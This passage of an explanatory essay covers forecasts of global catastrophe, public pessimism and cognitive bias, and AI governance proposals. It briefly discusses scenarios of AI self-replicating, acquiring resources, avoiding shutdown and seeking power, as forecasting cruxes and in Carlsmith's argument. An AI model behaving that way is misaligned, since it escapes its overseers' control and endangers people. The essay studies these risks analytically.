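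Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to narrow the gap by slowing the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing itself. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That could give testers time to find a dangerous flaw, but it is far shorter than the three years that the fastest rule in the table above took.

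The obstacles are the two that Haldane identified in 1924, and Amodei acknowledges both. He warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", and that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian governments. Critics also distrust Amodei himself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but a weaker objection to outside evaluators and legal limits, which would apply to Anthropic too.

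Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal power. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes this directive and reports forecasts collected in May and June from the institute's survey panel, LEAP. The panel estimated how likely the United States, Britain or the European Union was to limit the launch of a new AI system because of safety concerns. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also put it at 50% by 2030. The June directive did not count as such a limit because the models were already public.

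Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought that AI had already become dangerous enough to justify one. They cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold a model and the regulatory powers due to take effect in Europe in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

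The panel also considered whether AI might damage the governments that are supposed to control it. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected little change by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. The panel reasoned that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier. The forecast depends on the choice of index, since V-Dem already classifies India, one of the eight, as an autocracy.

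### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

The first evidence will come from the accord. Hiring an auditor by the deadline would show little, because it costs a company almost nothing. A company delaying a profitable model because an auditor found a serious problem would be much better evidence that the system works. The evidence would be stronger still if Congress turned the commitments into law and the law survived a change of president.

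A government restriction on a new AI model would be a sign that governance is catching up if testers found the danger and officials acted before anyone was harmed. A restriction imposed only after a disaster would mean that the warning had come too late and that governments were still learning from harm, as Haldane described.

The American and Chinese governments could show progress by using their channel during a real incident, or by agreeing on a way to check each other's largest computing centres. The gap would be widening if companies kept having the same kinds of security failure after audits began, or if anyone could download models as capable as those that governments had restricted a few months earlier. Researchers could also measure the delay between each new warning about AI and any binding rule that follows. If these delays shrink more slowly than the technology's doubling time,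 governments are still falling behind.

V-Dem's yearly counts of countries becoming more or less democratic will show whether the institutions that make and enforce such rules are recovering. Currently, 44 countries are becoming less democratic and 18 are becoming more democratic.

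## What the public expects and how bias shapes it

How governments handle these dangers depends partly on what voters expect, and many voters are pessimistic. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports an online survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, conducted in early 2013. Respondents were asked how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years, and that "humans will be wiped out". Of those surveyed, 54% put the chance of losing our way of life at 50% or higher, and 24% said the same about extinction. The average answers were 47% and 25%.

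Taken literally, the average answer put the chance of extinction above Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes of all kinds. But the lowest of the 11 possible answers meant 1 in 100 and the next meant 1 in 10, so nobody could answer 1 in 1,000. People who have no idea also tend to say "fifty-fifty", which here counts as a 50% chance of extinction. Answers about whether our way of life will end are also hard to interpret, because it would end if everyone became far richer.

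Randle and Eckersley suspect that respondents were expressing a general fear about the future more than a considered estimate. People under more personal stress gave higher chances of extinction, but stress accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Religious or moral outlook may matter more. Among those who put extinction at 50% or higher, 58% agreed that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil, compared with 29% of everyone else.

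Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in May and June 2021. Overall, 56% said climate change made them think "humanity is doomed", ranging from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. The yes-or-no question gave no date or probability, and Hickman and colleagues accept that this format can exaggerate agreement. Only 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children, so at least one in six thought humanity was doomed but did not report being hesitant.

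A differently worded question drew more optimistic answers. UNICEF's *Global outlook* reports that 57% of people aged 15 to 24 in 21 countries thought the world was becoming a better place with each generation, while 34% thought it was getting worse. Someone could believe without contradiction that life has improved with each generation and that climate change will end the improvement.

Not everyone who expects the end of the world dreads it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study, led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action to prevent disasters, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Billet told DW that people find global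 threats easier to bear if they expect a utopia to follow and expect to help bring it about.

It is also unclear how many people mean what they tell pollsters. In May 2012 one in seven people worldwide told Ipsos that the end of the world was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them took out large loans they would never have to repay. That is good evidence that most did not really believe the world would end in a particular month, but it is a weaker test of beliefs about the next century, because a 25% chance of extinction over 100 years is about 0.3% a year, too little to change most people's plans.

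### Better prospects for me than for everyone else

People are usually more optimistic about their own future than about their country's, and more optimistic about their country's than about the world's. Ipsos (2026) surveyed nearly 30,000 people in 38 markets for *Global Trends* and found that 55% were optimistic about the next year for themselves and their families, 36% for their country and 25% for the world.

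People look back on the past year in much the same way. Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) covers 23,642 adults in 30 countries, interviewed online in late 2025. Two-thirds (66%) called 2025 a bad year for their country, but only 50% called it a bad year for themselves and their family. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the figures were 90% and 70%. The gap was 40 points in France (85% and 45%), absent in India (62% for both) and slightly reversed in Singapore (45% and 48%).

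People know their own lives directly and learn about their country largely from the news, so the gap may arise because they are too pessimistic about the country. But a political crisis or rising debt can make a year bad for a country without making it bad for most families. People may also be too optimistic about themselves. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that American students thought they were less likely than their classmates to divorce or have an early heart attack, and more likely to enjoy their first job, though most of them cannot have been right.

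People are even more pessimistic about the world. In a 30-country security survey published in November, Ipsos (2026) found that 81% thought the world had become more dangerous over the past year and 64% expected another major conflict involving global powers within 25 years. Only 39% thought more things were getting better than worse. The belief that danger has grown is easy to defend, since 2025 had more active conflicts than any other year since 1946.

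Expectations for the next generation vary more between countries. According to KFGO, a Pew Research Center poll in 36 countries found that in the median country 57% thought today's children would be worse off financially than their parents, and 34% thought they would be better off. Answers also differ widely within the global South. In Pew Research Center's *Optimism about the future of the economy and views about political reform*, 75% of Indians expected children to be better off, but only 34% of Kenyans and 27% of South Africans did. Gallup Pakistan's *A Divided World Looks to 2026* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes a similar divide as optimism in the global South and anxiety in the West.

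Small changes of wording also make a large difference. When Ipsos asked a question with no middle option, 71% were optimistic that 2026 would be a better year for them. In an international survey reported by To Vima, 37% expected 2026 to be better than 2025, 25% expected it to be worse, and 38% chose neither.

Questions about measured trends are more useful for detecting bias, because they have right answers. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling described a 2017 poll in 14 countries that asked whether the share of people in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed the same or almost halved over the previous 20 years. Only 7% correctly said it had almost halved. Random guessing would have given 33%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result, and people were wrong in a consistent direction. Extreme poverty has, however, stopped falling in the years since 2019.

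### News and memory

The usual explanation for this pessimism starts with the news, where slow improvements tend to get less attention than sudden disasters. Between 1990 and 2026 the number of people in extreme poverty fell by an average of more than 110,000 a day, but no single day's fall was news. Readers encourage the imbalance by clicking more often on negative headlines. The psychologist Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of people who clicked by about 2%.

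Bad news explains why the present looks bad, but the news was bad in the past too, so news alone doesn't explain why people think the present is worse. Memory could explain this, because people forget bad events sooner than good ones, and the bad events they do remember lose more of their emotional force than good ones do.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose someone hears about 40 kind acts and 60 cruel ones, and counts each kind act as +1 and each cruel one as −1. The present scores −20. Years later, each kind act counts for 80% of its original value and each cruel one for 40%, so the same period scores 32 − 24 = +8. If the person still hears about the same mix of acts, the new present scores −20, and the past seems better even though people behave no differently.

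### The belief that people are getting worse

In *The illusion of moral decline*, the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) tested this explanation on the belief that morality is declining, a complaint the historian Livy made about his fellow Romans more than 2,000 years ago. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and people were no more likely to say so in recent years than in earlier ones. Results from 59 other countries were similar. Americans did recognise some improvements, such as better treatment of black people.

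In 2020 Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2000, 2010 and 2020, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 4.91 for 2000 to 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In a similar study, older people saw a larger decline than younger ones, but only because they were looking back over more years. In another, respondents thought that individuals had become worse with age and that younger generations were worse than the ones they replaced.

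To find out whether morality had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert used 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. Some were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020. If people had been getting steadily worse, the answers should have changed, but the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average. Surveys of 7.4 million people in other countries gave the same result.

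This is strong evidence against a steep decline, but it does not rule out a modest one. Individual answers differ so much that even a substantial trend explains little of that variation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of respondents who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A steady fall of that size would explain only about 0.5% of the variation.

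If news and memory explain why people perceive a decline, they should see less of it among those they know personally, because they mostly see those people behave well. In the made-up example, 80 kind acts and 20 cruel ones would score +60 now and +56 in memory, so friends would seem to have improved slightly. People should also see less decline in periods they cannot remember. Both predictions held. Respondents thought that people they knew had become kinder since 2005, while adults in general had become less kind. They also saw no significant decline before they were born.

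| Period rated | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the respondent's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the respondent turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Other explanations also fit. People may lose touch with friends who behave badly, and those who know nothing about two periods may give both the same rating. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that their results make the mechanism plausible but do not show that it causes the illusion. Their studies concern everyday kindness in the past and present, so they give no direct evidence about how people judge the chance of a future war or pandemic.

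### Why people may expect too little danger

Other habits of thought make people too optimistic, particularly about disasters that nobody alive has experienced. In *The Environment as Hazard* (1978), the geographers Ian Burton, Robert Kates and Gilbert White described how people on flood plains judge future floods by those they remember. A dam or levee prevents the small floods that would remind them of the danger. More people then build on the plain, and a flood large enough to overcome the defences does more damage. Someone who has lived through only minor pandemics may similarly underestimate the risk of a major one.

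Torres traces the old belief that humanity was indestructible partly to the Christian doctrine that every human has an immortal soul. The belief had nothing to do with the actual danger, and people would have found it just as reassuring if an asteroid had been approaching.

Underestimating how small risks add up can also change what people do. In 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some Americans that the chance of a fatal accident on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that it was about 1% over a lifetime of 40,000 journeys. These are the same risk, but 39% of those who heard the lifetime figure expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of those who heard the single-journey figure.

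Historical records can mislead people too, because winners leave more of them. Most of what we know about the Roman conquest of Gaul comes from Julius Caesar, who led it. The people he killed or enslaved left almost no account of it, so a history based on written sources tends to make the growth of an empire look better than it was. But the same bias can encourage pessimism when, as Kemp points out, the elites who lost most from a collapse are the ones who describe it. Evidence such as the height of skeletons helps correct both errors, because skeletons also survive from poor people who left no writing.

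The evidence for excess optimism about humanity's survival is mostly indirect, because it comes from studies of how people judge the risks of floods and car journeys. When Randle and Eckersley asked about extinction itself, people gave it a high probability. These mechanisms may therefore explain people's inaction on such risks better than their answers to pollsters.

### Whether a biased belief is false

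Optimists often argue that pessimists have watched too much news, and pessimists reply that optimists have led unusually safe lives. These are *debunking arguments*, which attack a belief by showing that its source is unreliable. They can show that someone has a poor reason for a belief, but not that the belief is false. For example, someone who in 2019 expected a pandemic because of a film was right despite the poor reason.

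Suppose a commentator predicts disaster 90% of the time when one is coming and 60% of the time when none is. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 20% should raise it to 27% after hearing the prediction, because (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27. If the commentator were so biased that they predicted disaster equally often in both cases, the prediction would be worthless, and the estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall below it.

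Both sides can make this argument, so it favours neither without evidence about which bias is larger. Mastroianni and Gilbert's case against moral decline is stronger than most debunking because they checked the belief against other data before explaining why people held it. Rosling could likewise compare answers about poverty with the poverty figures. Nobody can yet check beliefs about extinction in the next century this way. Buhler's suspicion that evolution makes people favour human survival has the same weakness, because there is no independent measure of whether the far future will be good.

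Debunking also fails when other people hold the same belief for better reasons. The Oxford Uehiro Centre suspects that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown, as others enjoyed the Mayan prophecy, but finds nothing similar in the behaviour of climate scientists who warn of catastrophe. Anyone who disputes those scientists' forecasts has to find a fault in their measurements or models.

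## What forecasters predict for this century

Forecasters who have made numerical predictions for this century mostly expect people to become richer and live longer. But in recent studies, the median forecasts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at between 9% and 20%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and disease. It also asked them dozens of shorter-range questions. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then moved into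 mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their own forecasts.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. This encourages accuracy if an informed group tends to be roughly right, but it also rewards people for predicting the group's opinion when the group is wrong. The institute gave separate prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

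The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Even the median superforecaster's 9% is high by historical standards. If the Black Death was the only catastrophe of this size in the past 2,000 years, the base rate for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 4%, less than half that forecast.

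Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' medians with the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. The figures for diseases come from a survey done after the tournament.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
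| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 17% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. By these figures, roughly one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. Their extinction estimate for nuclear war is close to Ord's figure, but his figure for engineered diseases is more than 300 times theirs. Ord also counts permanent losses short of extinction and looks 20 years further ahead, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

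Much of the debate about AI concerned whether it could kill everyone even if it tried. Participants with low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of yet, and that it would only have to succeed once.

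Disagreement about whether powerful AI would arrive explained only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI specialists. After the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction through AI without it. The AI specialists' median was 6%, compared with 2%, and was still six times as high as the superforecasters' estimate.

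Superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, in the survey after the tournament, when they were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth (five people) put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for specialists as a whole. This favours the lower estimates only if skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events several decades away, which nobody has shown. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers,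 perhaps because they are a small community that spends a lot of time discussing forecasts.

### Why months of argument changed few minds

Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but hardly any changed their forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong in time to embarrass them. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

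The first of these findings also has a more innocent explanation. If someone thinks that AI will be dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, they should make unremarkable forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. Debate took place in written comments, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original argument was forgotten. That participant had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts who volunteer for months of argument about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. The sample was unusual in its ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Of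 the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, as had 9% of the superforecasters.

Before publishing these results, the institute had already tried a different format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

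Over the project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their change of view to the project's arguments. The two sides still disagreed even though each could summarise the other's case well, which is moderate evidence against the idea that the XPT failed because people did not engage properly. However, 11 people on each side may be too few to tell.

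The two groups' expectations for the next few years did not explain much of their disagreement either. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found should, on average, close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Another strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, but they thought it too unlikely to expect to change their minds.

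Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Their risk forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including huge falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics then put the risk from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

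This suggests that many sceptics think AI is dangerous but slow. However, the question changed to cover a wider set of disasters as well as a longer period, and the wider set may explain the agreement as much as the longer period does. A 30% risk over a thousand years would average about 3.5% a century, some 30 times what the sceptics gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100. They must therefore expect either much more danger in later centuries or mostly disasters that humanity could recover from.

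The remaining disagreement was about how to reason about something new. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps. One example is an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Hadshar cites, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold.

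| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts with advanced skill | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to use it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive anyway | 40% |
| Some AI in use does seek power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. Lowering each by 15 percentage points would give 4%, and raising each by 15 points would give 33%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's steps but assigns modestly different probabilities to them can therefore reach a very different result.

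A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen, which takes more steps than pointing out that it never has. Another commenter agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that the argument for AI risk is wrong too. That reply is right about arguments in general, but the assumption of slow change did badly in the XPT's early results. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

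### More danger and longer lives

The institute's newer project, LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists as well as superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that LEAP uses repeated surveys to track their beliefs about AI, which the XPT could not do because it was a single event. In May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 2% and 5%.

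The organisers also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030, one in which progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant, and one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts differed greatly between the two scenarios, both in the survey on risks and in a second survey, held in June and July, on benefits.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
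|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

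The median expert put the risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in a world of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed adds danger because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, since some expected a smaller one to frighten people into protecting themselves first. The rise from 2% to 10% cannot be attributed to speed alone, because the forecasts are for two different worlds and the rapid one might also have weaker safety rules or fiercer competition between countries.

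Many of them think such a smaller disaster is likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a 31% chance by then for the experts. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in the systems that run essential services. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, so their low estimates of extinction are hard to dismiss as general optimism. The public gave only 35%, although people surveyed about extinction tend to give high probabilities.

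Experts also forecast large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares these forecasts with past trends. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The experts expected deaths from these diseases to fall by a third if AI progress is slow and by four-fifths if it is rapid. Many doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because most of these deaths occur in poor places with weak health systems. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty itself.

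Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected them to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, about the same as their growth in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of the industry through which they have usually grown.

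American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the next 77 years, to 2100, the median expert expected a gain of 16 years with rapid progress and six with slow progress. On this view, AI that outperforms the best doctors and scientists by 2030 would lengthen lives only a little faster than antibiotics, vaccines and heart surgery did. Amodei, who imagines 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10, would presumably find this forecast far too cautious.

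Forecasters don't expect any of this to make people feel much better about their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI was assumed to advance. Panellists pointed out that the average had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Some also expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or AI to leave many without a sense of purpose.

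The gains could still be valuable even if the average stayed flat. People may judge their lives by what they see around them, so that their standards rise with their incomes. The poll also leaves out anyone who has died, so a person who survives malaria at age three and later rates life at 5 brings the average down slightly.

An expert can predict both a life expectancy of 95 and a 15% chance of catastrophe without contradiction. The life expectancy is a median forecast, which describes the middle of the range of outcomes, and a 15% chance of disaster hardly affects the middle. People who quote only the median benefits therefore leave out much of what the panel expects.

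### What AI models predict

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that collects forecasts from four leading AI models and reports their median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, a 19% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 12.3% chance of one caused by AI. Both are roughly double the figures from the LEAP experts.

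| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

The 2022 and 2026 figures come from different groups of experts, so they don't show that experts became half as worried. Many of those in the XPT specialised in risks to humanity, and its AI figures in the table come from about 30 AI specialists, whereas LEAP includes economists and technologists who may never have worked on catastrophes. The XPT's participants also wrote out their reasoning and debated it for months. To find a trend, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question repeatedly, as LEAP could do in later surveys.

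Estimates of catastrophic risk depend even more on the threshold for catastrophe than on the choice of experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. In LEAP, where a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

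AIRO's forecasts are also hard to compare over time. It uses the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, so the line-up will change as companies release new ones, and the median could move without any change in the world. The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also varied, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so at least three of the four estimates must have been 4.5% or higher.

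In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of short-range forecasting. That is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to count them as independent evidence, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four were trained on human writing that includes a great deal of argument about AI risk.

### A health commission and some much higher numbers

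In October 2026 a Lancet Commission published a report on threats to human health (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). It lists 17 threats that the commission expects to cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life each by 2100. Most are familiar, such as obesity and climate change. Co-chair Natalia Kanem said that two of them, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine, carry a "non-zero risk" of human extinction this century. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

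With no past human extinctions to learn from, the commissioners used the XPT's figures, rounding the superforecasters' estimate of extinction through AI to 0.4% and giving 3% for the specialists. Their report shows that mainstream medicine now takes these forecasts seriously, but it provides no new evidence for them. The forecasts were four years old by then, and the tournament had closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also covered every way AI could cause extinction, including by pursuing its own goals, and not only malicious use.

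Some people who build AI give far higher numbers, and Anderson reports three of their estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years was more than 10%. The XPT's AI specialists gave less than a third of that probability for the whole period to 2100. Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

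People who quote such numbers tend to make them more definite than they were. The Forecasting Research Institute reports Amodei's 25% as an estimate of human extinction within a few decades, but the words Anderson quotes mention neither extinction nor a date, and could also describe a dictatorship or a war. Even Karger, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, gave 6% and 1% as the XPT's estimates of extinction through AI, when they are its estimates of extinction from any cause.

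It is hard to know how much weight these individuals' estimates deserve. They can see models that their companies have not released, and Hubinger studies how AI goes wrong. But people who already feared AI are more likely to take a job making it safe, and reporters are more likely to quote a chief executive who says 25% than one who says 1%. A company may also benefit if people think its product is powerful enough to end the world. The estimates could still be right, but a handful of well-known people cannot replace a panel whose members were chosen before anyone knew what they would say.

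### What a small probability means

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary so much partly because people find very small probabilities hard to express. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In a survey of the public alongside the XPT, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. People asked for a percentage tend to choose a number between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of unlikely events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Examples of very rare events in the question may have strengthened the effect.

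A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, thought this affected the tournament's participants less, because many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change the participants' estimates a thousandfold. The catastrophe estimates of 9% and 20% are probably less affected, since people use probabilities of that size every day.

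CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can mislead because our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. In its example, you know that one side of a six-sided die has a star and two do not, but you have not seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because as many as four sides might have one.

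The lower number is the probability you have positive reason to believe, and the higher one is the probability you cannot rule out. A forecaster who has to give one figure for AI must pick something in between, and two people with the same knowledge may pick very differently. This could explain some of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, if the sceptics count only the risk they have evidence for and the worried group also counts risk that nobody has been able to rule out.

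## How past long-range forecasts and wagers turned out

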